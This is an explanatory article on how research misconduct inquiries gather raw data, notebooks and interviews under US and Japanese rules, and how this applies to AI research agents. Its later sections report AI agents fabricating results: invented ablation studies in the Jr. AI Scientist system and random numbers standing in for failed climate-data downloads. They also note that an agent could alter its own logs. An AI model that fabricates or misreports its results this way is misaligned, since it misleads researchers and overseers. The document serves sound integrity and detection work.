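# Raw data, lab notebooks and interviews in research misconduct inquiries, and their counterparts for AI research agents

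## What a misconduct inquiry must prove, and what records exist

Research misconduct is fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in scientific work. When someone accuses a scientist of it, the scientist's institution has to establish what happened in the laboratory. The published paper is poor evidence of that, because an author could write the same paper without running any of the experiments. Investigators therefore examine the research record, which is the data and documents that contain the results, from the first instrument readings and notebook entries to drafts and the article itself. They also question the people who did the work.

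Papers written by AI systems raise the same difficulty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a system that produces a manuscript has not necessarily discovered anything. The claim may rest on a weak baseline (the older method the new one is compared with), an experiment that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or one result picked afterwards from many attempts. Readers often cannot detect these problems from the manuscript alone.

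### Fabrication, falsification and honest error

In the United States, the main regulation for biomedical and behavioural research is the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), 42 CFR Part 93. It covers research supported by the Public Health Service, a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The department issued Part 93 in 2005 and revised it in September 2024. Institutions must follow the revised version for allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026. The 2005 version applies to earlier allegations unless the institution and the accused both choose the new one in writing. The department's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees the institutions and publishes non-binding guidance.

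Under the rule, fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. A researcher who fills in a table of blood pressures for patients who never existed has fabricated data. Falsification means manipulating the materials, equipment or processes of real research, or changing or omitting its data, so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately. A researcher who runs ten experiments, drops the three that failed and describes the other seven as the whole study may have falsified the record without changing any numbers. Plagiarism, the third form of misconduct, is the use of another person's ideas or words without credit. Investigators test for it mainly by comparing texts.

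Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct. The department proposed a definition of honest error in 2023 but dropped it because most commenters thought it unnecessary. Institutions instead have the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025). An institution need not disprove honest error if there is no evidence of it, but it must consider any evidence that exists, whether or not the accused provided it.

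The guidance also suggests that a committee check whether the mistake is scientifically plausible for that experiment, whether it happened once or is part of a pattern across papers and grant applications, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct the data. Where there are many errors, the committee can examine whether most of them moved the data towards the hypothesis. Careless errors should move the data away from the hypothesis about as often as towards it, so a long series of errors that all favour it is hard to attribute to carelessness.

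### The elements of a finding

A finding of misconduct has three requirements. The conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the institution must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence.

Accepted practices come from Part 93, the policies of the Public Health Service's funding agencies, and the professional codes and norms common among the researchers and institutions those agencies fund. These practices can therefore change as agencies write new policies, including policies on the use of AI.

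The second element concerns the accused person's state of mind. The revised rule defines the three terms used to describe it, which the 2005 rule left undefined.

- To act intentionally is to act with the aim of carrying out the act. A researcher who copies a band in a gel image in order to show a protein that was absent acts intentionally.
- To act knowingly is to act with awareness of the act. A co-author who submits that image, aware of the alteration, acts knowingly.
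- To act recklessly is to propose, perform, review or report research with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A laboratory head whose technician has warned that some readings look invented, and who publishes them without checking, acts recklessly.

Under the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), a finding of recklessness requires evidence that the person knew of the risk and was indifferent to it. Poor practice alone is not enough. Arguing that the person should have taken more care is also not enough, unless he or she knew of a risk in the particular circumstances. An institution may find that someone acted both intentionally and knowingly, but it cannot combine a finding of recklessness with either of these.

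Committees have to infer a researcher's state of mind from evidence. The Office of Research Integrity names several kinds of evidence for intentional and knowing conduct: manipulated images, since manipulation requires a positive act; falsifications that all support one hypothesis; a motive, such as a referee's demand for a further result; and a number or pattern of falsifications that could not have arisen otherwise. Emails from the time, computer drives and their metadata, successive versions of a manuscript, and interviews may help. Committees thus use the same records to determine whether the reported experiment took place and what its author knew when reporting it.

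Preponderance of the evidence means that, given the evidence for and against, a claim is more likely true than not. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal cases require. The institution or the department bears the burden of proof. The respondent (the person accused) must prove any affirmative defence he or she raises, but whoever decides the case must give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error when judging whether the institution has proved its case.

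### The stages of a proceeding

In Part 93, "inquiry" means only the second stage of what people ordinarily call a misconduct inquiry, and the whole process is called a "proceeding". The Department of Health and Human Services sets out the stages as follows.

The first step is an assessment. An institutional official, usually the research integrity officer, reviews readily accessible information and decides whether the allegation falls within the definition of misconduct, concerns research that the rule covers, and is credible and specific enough that potential evidence can be identified. The official must act promptly but has no fixed deadline. The department proposed a 30-day limit but withdrew it after many commenters objected, some arguing that haste could interfere with securing records.

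If the allegation passes, the institution takes the relevant records into secure custody and opens the inquiry, an initial review of the evidence. It has 90 days to complete the inquiry and must document the reasons in its report if it needs longer. The inquiry decides only whether a full investigation is warranted. That requires a reasonable basis for thinking that the allegation concerns misconduct and preliminary signs that it may have substance. The institution cannot find misconduct at this stage or decide whether the conduct was intentional, knowing or reckless, but it can close the case if it determines that the respondent made an honest error.

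The investigation must begin within 30 days of the decision to hold one, and the institution has 180 days to complete it. In that time, the institution must examine all relevant records, record interviews with the respondent, the complainant and available witnesses, draft a report, give the respondent up to 30 days to comment, make a final decision, and send the file to ORI. An institution that cannot finish in time must ask ORI in writing for an extension. The investigation committee recommends for or against a finding of misconduct on each allegation. If it recommends a finding, its report must identify who committed the misconduct, the type of misconduct, and the person's state of mind.

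The Institutional Deciding Official, a senior official who cannot also be the research integrity officer, makes the decision. Without extensions, a case can take up to about 300 days from the opening of the inquiry. The rule covers events up to six years before the allegation, and older ones if the respondent has continued to use or cite the disputed work or if public health is at stake.

Part 93 lets institutions decide how to handle cases that don't involve Public Health Service support. Other countries and funders use different definitions, stages and deadlines.

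### What an AI research agent is

An AI research agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act. The model is a program trained on large quantities of text, and by itself it can only produce text. To act, it writes a request in a set format, called a tool call, for example to create a file, run a program or search the literature. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces its next step, and the cycle repeats.

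Ding and colleagues count a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. A chatbot that answers one question at a time, with a person directing every step, does not qualify. Some agents only propose hypotheses, while others go from an idea to a finished manuscript. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) use the term "agentic AI" for systems that handle complex tasks, such as coding, with some degree of planning and autonomy.

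Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test whether a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate. The agent writes code and launches it. The program crashes, so the agent reads the error message, fixes the code and tries again. Each execution of the experiment is a run, with its own code version, settings and random seed, a number that determines the computer's random choices so that they can be repeated later. A run leaves result files, which perhaps record the accuracy after each pass through the data or the classifier's answer for every test image. After thirty runs, including some that failed and some that tried different settings, the agent puts a few numbers in a table and writes a paper around them.

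An AI research agent can leave two sets of records. The working directory is the folder containing its code, settings, result files and paper. The session log records its messages, tool calls and tool outputs in order. Some entries in the log are stronger evidence than others. If a program printed an accuracy of 71.3% and the model later wrote that the method had reached 73%, the log contains both the program's original output and the model's self-report. A self-report is a statement by the agent about its own work, and it can be wrong.

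Outsiders cannot always obtain such records. Some earlier automated laboratories were designed to keep them. Ding and colleagues describe the "Robot Scientist" programme, which ran experiments in yeast genomics two decades ago and logged its hypotheses and the provenance of its results in machine-readable form. Public releases of recent systems are less complete. Of the 24 working systems in the survey whose papers were coded in full, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and includes two systems that predate language-model agents, although the pattern is the same without them. The figures cover only public releases. A developer may hold complete logs that it has never published, and an institution with the power to secure records could ask for them.

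### How the rule applies to an agent's work

Part 93 contains no separate offence for AI. In August 2026, the Office of Research Integrity released guidance on generative AI that applies the existing standard, and under it a committee needs proof beyond the output of AI detectors. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, a commentary by the consulting firm Ankura, notes that because fabrication concerns data or results, an invented citation in an ordinary paper may not qualify, but one in a literature review could, since the references there can themselves be the data. Ankura also notes that the guidance does not specify which AI-generated materials a researcher should keep.

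An agent cannot easily be the accused. The Department of Health and Human Services defines a respondent, the person accused, as an "individual", although its rule elsewhere uses the wider term "person", which includes corporations and other legal entities. The natural reading is that responsibility falls on the people who set the agent to work and put their names on its paper. Recklessness may well be the hardest thing to prove against them, since it would depend on what they knew about the risk that the agent would misreport its results. An investigator would need the agent's records to learn whether the reported runs took place, and the people's emails, drafts and interview answers to learn what they knew.

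The table sets the main sources of evidence in a laboratory case beside their nearest counterparts for an agent.

| Laboratory | AI research agent | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data: measurements as first recorded | Result files that each run wrote | Close |
| Laboratory notebook | Session log | Close, though software keeps the log |
| Colleague who saw the work | Another agent, on the same project or brought in later | Doubtful |
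| Interview with the accused | Prompt that asks the agent about its work | Doubtful |

The two close matches are documents made during the work, while the two doubtful ones are forms of testimony. A colleague has a separate memory of events, but a second agent may run on the same model as the first and may have seen only the files. A person in an interview can recall the experiment, whereas an agent questioned afterwards produces new text and may or may not have the session log to consult.

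## Asking for the raw data

The simplest check on a doubtful result is to ask the author for the measurements behind it. Someone who ran the experiment should have them. Many authors send nothing, though most of them have probably just neglected an email. The strength of their silence as evidence of misconduct depends on who asked and how often honest people fail to answer that kind of request.

### Who can ask, and what they can compel

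Many journals require authors to share data on request, but readers cannot compel them to and depend on the journal to enforce the rule. For *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, Savage and Vickers (2009) requested data from ten researchers who had published in two journals with explicit sharing rules. Three did not reply, four refused, two had email addresses that no longer worked, and one asked for more details. When Savage and Vickers reminded the four who had refused of the journal's rule, none changed their answer.

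An editor has the most power before publication, when he or she can decline to review or publish a paper until the data arrive. A journal can avoid singling anyone out by asking for data with every submission. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how the journal *Anaesthesia* requested patient data and statistical code for every randomised trial that it sent to reviewers over nine months. After publication, an editor can correct or retract an article but cannot search a laboratory. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, has a flowchart for suspected fabrication in which the editor contacts the author and, if necessary, alerts the author's institution. *No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) notes that editors rarely alert an institution without definitive evidence, because they customarily presume an honest mistake.

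An institution can order its own staff and students to hand over their records and discipline them if they refuse. It can also take custody of the records itself (see the next section). It usually has less power over a co-author at another university, or over a company that collected the data.

### How often authors supply data

Tsuyoshi Miyakawa handled 180 manuscripts as editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain* between 2017 and September 2019. For 41 of them, he asked for the raw data before he would send the paper to reviewers. He chose papers whose results looked "too beautiful to be true", for instance because the measurements varied very little across a small number of samples or a treatment had an enormous effect. Authors withdrew 21 manuscripts without sending any data. The other 20 came back with some material, but Miyakawa rejected 19 of those because the data were insufficient. He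 sent the remaining paper to reviewers and later accepted it.

The 19 rejections are more informative than the 21 withdrawals because Miyakawa could examine what the authors had sent. Nine manuscripts came with partial data or none, seven had data that did not match the results in the paper, and two contained duplicated images or inappropriate cuts and pastes. Miyakawa allows that some authors may have withdrawn because they did not want to gather the files or preferred a journal that would not ask for them. He had also asked for exact p-values and corrections for multiple tests, but he doubts that these requests were the main reason for the withdrawals.

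Miyakawa also suggests that more than a quarter of the 180 manuscripts may have involved fabrication. That estimate deserves little weight, because it comes from two Twitter polls in which researchers guessed at the answer. He himself calls it rough and casual speculation.

Other journals later published 14 of the 40 manuscripts that the authors had withdrawn or Miyakawa had rejected. He could no longer block publication, but 12 of the 14 appeared in journals that required or recommended sharing data with readers, so he wrote to their authors and asked for the data behind one figure. Ten did not respond. One sent data for a single sample per condition instead of six, and one declined, saying the data contained new findings.

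Miyakawa picked papers that already looked suspicious, so his results don't show how ordinary authors behave. Gabelica and colleagues (2022) studied 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share their data on reasonable request. According to a summary in *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*, 93.1% of the authors declined or did not respond, and 6.9% supplied usable data.

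Surgical researchers also rarely share their data when asked. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* describes an attempt to get data from 130 trials, which succeeded for four. Eleven research teams refused, citing reasons such as a lack of ethics approval for sharing, a lack of time and an existing arrangement with another group. These are ordinary reasons, but a fabricator could give any of them too. Another four teams agreed to share their data but never sent it.

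Raw data can reveal a lot when they do arrive. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, screened 526 randomised trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020 and published the results in 2021. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that he concluded 73 trials (14%) contained false data and 43 (8%) were fatally flawed. He found false data in 44% of the trials for which he had individual patient data (the separate measurements for each patient), compared with 2% of those for which he had only the manuscript. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* also cites the 44% figure.

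Selection may explain some of this gap, if the journal tended to ask for patient data when a trial already looked odd. But individual patient data can also reveal problems that a table of averages hides, such as the same block of values repeated for different people. The 2% is therefore better read as the share of trials that Carlisle could identify as false without patient data, rather than the share that were false.

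### What a refusal proves

These figures allow a rough calculation of how much a refusal should raise suspicion. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a refusal if the accusation is true divided by its probability if the accusation is false. A ratio of 1 means that a refusal makes no difference.

Suppose that 2% of papers contain fabricated data. Miyakawa cites a review of surveys in which 1.97% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data or results at least once, which is only a stand-in for the share of papers. Suppose also that every fabricator fails to send data when a reader asks, and that 93% of honest authors fail too, as in Gabelica's study. Fabricators are then only 1/0.93, or about 1.08, times as likely as honest authors to fail to send data. This is the likelihood ratio.

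If 200 of 10,000 papers were fabricated and a reader requested the data for all of them, the reader would receive nothing from the 200 fabricators and nothing from 9,114 of the 9,800 honest authors. Fabricated papers would make up 200 of those 9,314 cases, so failing to receive the data would raise the probability of fabrication only from 2% to about 2.1%. The probability would be even lower because some fabricators would invent a data file and send it.

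A formal demand from an institution is different because honest people can usually comply with it. They have a reason to search for the files, and they cannot ignore the message. The table assumes, for illustration, that 10% of honest researchers would still fail to produce their records because a disk had broken or a student had left with the notebooks. The last column also assumes that other evidence, such as a detailed complaint from a colleague, has already raised the suspicion to 20%.

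| Request | Honest people who supply nothing | Likelihood ratio | A 2% suspicion becomes | A 20% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email from a reader | 93% (Gabelica) | 1.08 | 2.1% | 21% |
| Formal demand from an institution | 10% (assumed) | 10 | 17% | 71% |

Failure to answer a formal demand is much stronger evidence, but it would not establish misconduct on its own. A 17% probability is far below the preponderance standard, which requires more than 50%. The result depends on the age of the work and the field's record-keeping habits. If half of honest researchers would have lost the records of a ten-year-old experiment, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, and a 20% probability of misconduct rises only to 33%.

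### How the law treats missing records

Part 93, the American rule, specifies when missing records count as evidence against the accused. The 2024 revision narrowed this provision considerably, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2024) shows by comparing the old and new texts.

Under the 2005 version, missing records were evidence of misconduct if the respondent had destroyed them, had failed to keep them despite having the opportunity, or had kept them but not produced them in time. The institution had to prove that the respondent had done this intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the conduct departed significantly from accepted practice. For example, recklessly keeping no notebook in a field where everyone keeps one could count as evidence of misconduct.

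The 2024 version keeps only two situations in which a lack of records is evidence of misconduct. In the first, the institution proves that the respondent destroyed the records intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegation. In the second, the respondent claims to have the records but refuses to provide them on request. The provision no longer includes careless record-keeping.

The change may matter less in practice than the wording suggests. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed deleting the whole section on evidentiary standards, then restored it after commenters objected. It explained that the new text does not cover every situation in which an institution may draw an adverse inference, that is, treat missing evidence as a sign that it would have been unfavourable. A committee can still draw an inference from an absent notebook, but it has to justify that inference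 from the facts of the case.

Japan puts more of the burden on the accused. Its education and science ministry's guidelines of 26 August 2014 allow a committee to find misconduct if there is evidence of it and the accused cannot dispel the suspicion because raw data, notebooks or other basic records are missing. The guidelines make exceptions for researchers who took proper care but lost their records for reasons beyond their control, such as a disaster, and for records older than a reasonable retention period. Iwate University's *Manual for Preventing Misconduct in Research Activities* (2018) explains that the Japanese definition of misconduct covers gross neglect of a researcher's basic duty of care as well as intentional acts.

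An investigation can continue even if a researcher says a disaster destroyed the raw data. A professor at Okayama University told investigators that the hard disk with his cancer data had fallen and broken in an earthquake in June 2018, and that chemicals had spilled on the paper copies. The university still found at least 113 instances of fabrication in his article, according to Retraction Watch's *Earthquake destroyed data, claims Japanese prof found to have faked results* (2023).

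### The Iwate University case

A case at Iwate University shows how a committee can use missing records alongside other evidence. Retraction Watch reported the case in January 2026 in *Professor suspended after Japanese university finds fishy results in sushi paper*. In March 2025, the university had received a complaint about a paper comparing ways of freezing salmon for sashimi. The complaint alleged that the freezing conditions in the paper differed from those the authors had used.

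Iwate University's *研究活動における特定不正行為の調査結果について（概要）* (2025) summarizes the university's investigation. A committee of six, three of them from outside the university, asked the authors for their notebooks and raw data. The authors supplied raw data from their tests on the thawed fish, but no record of how they had frozen it. They also supplied many photographs and videos, but none confirmed the conditions described in the paper.

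The committee also questioned the authors and examined successive drafts. It learned that the professor who attended the freezing on one of the two machines had not noted its model number or settings. A graduate student realised these details were necessary only when writing the paper. The professor suggested taking them from a video of the experiment, from other publications or from websites. The student copied a model number and freezing conditions from two earlier papers, but the model number was for a different machine. The paper also included measurements that nobody had taken on the day. For the other machine, the student first told the committee that records existed and could be produced, and later that the notes were lost.

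The committee accepted that the authors had frozen the fish, but it found, based on the missing records and the other facts, that they had fabricated the experimental conditions. It held the student, the professor and the paper's corresponding author responsible. Two of the three appealed, but the university dismissed the appeals because they contained no new evidence. It suspended the professor for a month.

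The wrong model number would be strong evidence under any of these rules. The missing freezing records might have counted separately under the 2005 American provision, since the authors could have kept them and did not. They would probably not have counted under the 2024 provision, because nobody destroyed them after the complaint. The student's notes are a harder case, because the student first claimed to have them and then reported them lost. An American committee applying the 2024 provision could still have reached the same finding, but would have had to rely more on the copied details and the interviews.

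### Asking someone other than the accused

Sometimes an outside organisation should have its own record of the work. In December 2014, Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green of Columbia University reported in *Science* that a short conversation with a gay canvasser could change voters' views on same-sex marriage for months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who were planning a similar study, had trouble matching the reported response rates. They contacted the survey firm that LaCour had supposedly used, which told them that it did not know the project and had never employed the staff member they asked for.

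In May 2015, Broockman, Kalla and Peter Aronow published these and other irregularities. LaCour did not produce the original survey data, and *Science* retracted the article later that month without his agreement. The firm's answer was much stronger evidence than an unanswered email, because honest researchers often fail to send data. A firm that has surveyed thousands of people for a client would almost always know about the job.

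### Asking an agent

When an AI research agent is asked for raw data, the greater concern is that it will supply convincing fabricated data, not that it will fail to reply. A language model can write a plausible table of results whether or not the experiment took place, and it may treat the request as an instruction to generate data.

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) report something close to this in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. The system they built at the University of Tokyo, Jr. AI Scientist, starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve on the method, and writes a new paper. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, writes the experimental code, and the surrounding software executes it. When the experiments are finished, a writing agent drafts the paper from summaries of the results, then revises it after AI reviewers criticise the draft.

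During revision, a reviewer would ask for more thorough ablation studies, which remove or alter one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The writing agent often responded by describing ablation studies that nobody had run. The reviewer then gave the paper a higher score, because it saw only the text and could not check the result files.

Miyai and colleagues explicitly told the writing agent not to invent data or results when a reviewer asked for a new experiment, and gave it detailed, structured summaries of the real results. The summaries helped more. When the agent lacked enough correct information, it still tended to invent results despite the instruction. The team then checked three finished papers, produced with both remedies in place, against the code and result files. At least two described auxiliary experiments that had never taken place. These were in the supporting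 analyses, where a reader is less likely to notice them, rather than in the main results.

Miyai and colleagues report that the fabrication happened often but give no rate, and they used a model from 2025, so a newer one might behave differently. Their case also differs from a request for raw data, because the reviewers asked for additional experiments, not for the data behind existing ones. In both cases, though, someone asks the agent for evidence that may not exist, and if it doesn't, the honest answer is to say so.

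An agent can also invent data when no reviewer has asked for any. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogued 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group had built for Earth science. When a download failed, agents sometimes filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers. In another run, every route to a climate archive failed, the last at a payment page, and the agent invented the data. A person discovered this only by reading the final response. Early versions of the systems also produced synthetic climate averages and cited real datasets as their source.

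Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that the catalogue illustrates types of failure and cannot show how often they occur. In response to the failures, they added a checker that stops any code that substitutes random numbers for missing data, and it has caught real cases. They also now require a tool that cannot reach its source to report the failure and name what is missing. These measures make it easier for an agent to answer that it has no data, but they work only for the patterns the developers anticipated.

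In a misconduct inquiry, an investigator should ask the person who ran the agent for the stored output files of every run, including failed ones, together with the code, settings and session log. The agent should not assemble this material. In Jr. AI Scientist, for example, the coding agent could write to any file in its working directory, so a similar agent asked to gather the evidence could add to it or change it. Even with the original files, the investigator still needs to check whether a number in the paper came from the right run.

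Outside records can help here, as they did with LaCour. If an agent claims to have downloaded a dataset, the archive's server may have logged the download, and a company that rents out computing time may have a record of whether a job ran. The agent normally cannot edit either record. A server log with no successful download would be strong evidence that the paper's data came from somewhere else.

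Missing files are harder to interpret. Of the systems that Ding and colleagues coded in full, 62% had no public random seeds or execution traces. If their developers are typical of honest ones, the likelihood ratio for failing to publish such records is at most 1/0.62, or about 1.6, which would raise a 2% suspicion to no more than 3.2%. Failing to produce the records after a formal demand should be more revealing, since software can save session logs automatically. But many people run agents on temporary cloud machines that erase their disks when a job ends, so an honest researcher could lose everything. Under the 2024 American rule, such a loss before any allegation would not by itself be evidence of misconduct. Iwate required its researchers to keep experimental records for five years after publication, and an institution could set a similar requirement for session logs and result files.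 A researcher who then had no log would at least have broken a known rule.

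## Securing the records of a laboratory or an agent

A researcher asked to send in a notebook can rewrite it first, so institutions collect the records themselves at the start of an inquiry and keep them under lock. This is called sequestration. Section 93.305 of the American rule sets out how they must do this, and most of its requirements suit an AI agent's files as well as a laboratory's. But an agent's records are harder to secure, because the agent can often rewrite its own and outside companies hold some of the others.

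### What section 93.305 requires

Once an official decides that an allegation warrants an inquiry, the institution must promptly take all reasonable and practical steps to obtain the records it needs. Whenever possible, it must do this before or at the same time as it tells the respondent about the allegation. This keeps a guilty respondent from deleting or altering files first, and protects an innocent one from later accusations of tampering. If the committee learns of another notebook or computer during the inquiry, the institution must secure that too.

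The Office of Research Integrity's *Research Records* (2025) lists what an institution may need to take. The list includes forensic copies of hard drives, notebooks that record how samples were prepared and in what order, graphing files, and the orders and results of core facilities (shared laboratories that run experiments for other groups). Ideally, a reviewer should be able to trace a questioned figure back to its source data.

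The institution must then inventory what it has secured, so that it can notice if anything goes missing and the respondent can point out anything relevant the institution overlooked. The inventory in the investigation report need not name every file. Universities had objected to identifying everything a committee secured but never read, and the Department of Health and Human Services explained that a summary of the types of files or emails would be enough.

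The institution should also document the chain of custody, meaning who is responsible for the records and where they are at each point. Otherwise, a respondent could argue that someone changed a file after the institution took it. COGR, an association of American research institutions, offers sample forms for the inventory, receipts and custody log on its *Research Integrity* page.

Copies are acceptable if they are substantially equivalent to the originals as evidence. Copying helps most with shared instruments, since locking up a microscope would stop everyone else's work. A copied file should keep its place in the folder structure and its metadata, such as its creation date. A screenshot of a spreadsheet would not be equivalent, because it leaves out the formulas behind the values and any record of when they were edited.

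Where appropriate, the institution must give the respondent copies of the records or supervised access to them. Respondents need the records to answer the allegation, and often to continue their research. Supervision keeps the originals unchanged. The Office of Research Integrity recommends that the institution consult its lawyers before taking records that include patient files, because privacy law may apply.

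The institution must keep everything it sequestered for seven years after the proceeding or any related federal proceeding ends, whichever is later. This includes physical objects and evidence that the committee never relied on. The Office of Research Integrity can request any of this material when it reviews the case, and a reviewer who doubts the committee's reasoning may want to see what the committee set aside.

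### The Dias case at Rochester

Three reviews at the University of Rochester found no misconduct by the physicist Ranga Dias before a fourth found that he had fabricated data. Dias had claimed to discover the first room-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Known superconductors need extreme cold or very high pressure, so a practical version would be valuable. *Superconductivity scandal* (Garisto, 2024), an investigation for *Nature*, describes how the physicists James Hamlin and Brad Ramshaw examined problems in the data, and how institutions missed the warning signs.

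A commentary from the University of Göttingen (2024) attributes the change in the fourth round to a decision to interview the students who had worked on the experiment. The students could not connect the published data with the measurements they had made. *Nature* retracted the paper, which was about a compound of lutetium and hydrogen, in 2023.

The fourth investigation took ten months, covered 16 allegations and ended on 8 February 2024, according to The Hindu. Journalists at *Nature* later found its 124-page report among court documents. *Nature*'s *How a physicist faked his blockbuster superconductivity claims* says the report concluded that Dias had committed fabrication, falsification and plagiarism and had deliberately misled his co-authors and journal editors. A statement on his behalf in the Rochester Beacon's *Journal retracts second article led by UR physicist* (2023) had denied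 any misconduct and defended the paper's conclusions. He no longer works at the university, Pesquisa FAPESP reports.

The students' interview answers were damaging because the students had made measurements that could be compared with the paper. A committee could not have made that comparison from the paper and its lead author's explanation alone, and with only the files it might have struggled to tell which measurement belonged to which figure.

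The case also shows the danger of letting the accused supply the data. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Science* and *Nature* had reported allegations that Dias fabricated data to obstruct an investigation of another paper. If an institution copies the laboratory's computers before the respondent learns of the complaint, the respondent cannot have prepared the copied files in response to it.

### What to secure when an agent did the work

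If someone alleges that a paper written by an AI research agent reports experiments that never took place, the institution should first stop the agent if it is still running, because it may overwrite result files or delete temporary ones as part of its routine work. The institution can then suspend the agent's access, copy the entire disk, and ask outside companies to preserve their logs. It should do all this before it notifies the person who ran the agent, who could otherwise have the files deleted with one instruction.

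The table lists the records to secure. One of them, a data hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, so two people can compare hashes to check that they have the same dataset.

| Record | Who or what writes it | Could the agent have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Session log, with tool outputs | The software around the model | Yes, if the log is in a folder the agent can edit; otherwise normally no |
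| Working directory | The agent and the programs it runs | Yes |
| Code version | The agent writes the code; version-control software records each saved version | Yes in the agent's own copy; normally no on a server that forbids rewriting history |
| Settings and random seeds | The agent, or a program that saves them when a run starts | Usually yes |
| Data hashes | A program on the agent's machine, or the archive that published the data | Yes for the first; no for the archive's copy |
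| Model version and instructions | The model's provider, the software's developer and the researcher | Possibly in local files; normally no in the provider's records |
| Messages between agents | The software that delivers them | Yes, if they pass through shared files that the agent can edit |
| Computing and billing logs | The cloud company or university computing centre | Normally no |

The session log is the most useful record, but its value depends on where the software stores it. If a system such as Jr. AI Scientist saved its log in the working directory, which its coding agent could edit freely, an investigator could not rule out later changes.

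Even an unaltered tool output does not prove that an experiment took place, because a program prints whatever it is written to print. An agent could write a one-line script that displays "accuracy: 71.3%" and trains nothing. The log would then contain genuine program output, and only the code would show that there had been no experiment. The investigator therefore needs the code as it stood when the run started, which may differ from the final version in the folder.

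The instructions given to an agent are evidence about people as well as about the agent. They include the system prompt (standing text that the model receives before any request) and whatever the researcher typed afterwards. An instruction from the researcher to leave out every run that failed to beat the older method would be direct evidence of intent. The exact model version is also worth recording, because a provider can change the model without changing the product name.

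Messages between agents can show where an error began. If one agent runs the experiments and another writes the paper, a wrong number can look the same in the finished paper whether the writing agent copied it from the summary it received or invented it.

Billing logs can show that a job used 95 minutes of processor time on a particular afternoon, which would be consistent with a claimed run, though they contain no scientific results. If the paper reports thirty long runs and the company billed for two, the difference needs an explanation.

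### What the August 2026 guidance asks institutions to keep

The Office of Research Integrity's guidance on generative AI does not prescribe a list like this one but, as Ankura observes, leaves that choice to institutions. The office's announcement of the guidance does not mention preservation.

Institutions therefore rely mostly on the general rules on sequestration. In a summary of the guidance published on Mondaq, a law firm applies the seven-year retention rule to AI-generated outputs, prompt histories and related materials. That seems right for anything an institution has already sequestered. But the seven years start when a proceeding ends, so the rule does not oblige a researcher to keep a session log before anyone complains. Such a duty would have to come from a funder, a journal or the institution's own policy. According to the same summary, the guidance encourages but does not require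 institutions to cover the creation and preservation of data in their policies on generative AI.

Automatic deletion makes this gap more serious. The National Law Review warns that AI tools may not save prompts, outputs and usage logs by default, and that some delete them quickly or overwrite them as the user works. According to the summary on Mondaq, it is unsettled whether such deletion could count as intentional or knowing destruction of records. Under the 2024 provision on missing records, a loss before any complaint would not in itself count against the researcher. The researcher's position is much weaker if they know of the allegation and know that the log will be deleted in a week, but do nothing to save it.

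Ankura advises institutions to decide in advance when to preserve prompts, outputs, uploaded materials, system metadata, information about the model and intermediate files. The firm's own recommendation is close to the checklist above, and its main omissions are cloud companies' logs and messages between agents.

### A complete record of one run

An investigator who has all these files may still not know which run produced which number. A provenance record solves this by documenting how the files and results are connected. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops technical standards for the web, published a general scheme for such records called PROV.

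PROV describes everything using three types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a dataset or a number in a table. An activity, such as a run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, in PROV's sense, bears responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so both an AI research agent and the researcher who started it are agents.

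The invented record below covers one accuracy figure in a paper about an image classifier. It gives only the first four characters of each hash.

| Item | PROV type | Contents | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | Entity | 71.3%, in the paper's main results table | Derived from the metrics file |
| Metrics file | Entity | 7,130 correct out of 10,000; hash 9c41 | Derived from the predictions file |
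| Predictions file | Entity | The classifier's answer for each of 10,000 test images; hash 27be | Generated by run 17 |
| Run 17 | Activity | 3 March 2026, 14:02 to 15:37; ended without an error | Used the code, settings, data and software listed below |
| Code | Entity | Version 4e8b, with no unsaved changes | Used by run 17 |
| Settings | Entity | Learning rate 0.001; 30 passes through the training data; seed 42 | Used by run 17 |
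| Data | Entity | Training images, hash b503; test images and correct labels, hash e19a | Used by run 17 |
| Software and hardware | Entity | Version of every program library; one graphics processor | Used by run 17 |
| Model call 212 | Activity | The model's request to start run 17, with the prompt that preceded it | Led to run 17 |
| AI research agent | Agent | Exact model version; hash of its instructions | Responsible for call 212 and run 17 |
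| Researcher | Agent | Name and account of the person who started the project | The AI research agent acted on this person's behalf |

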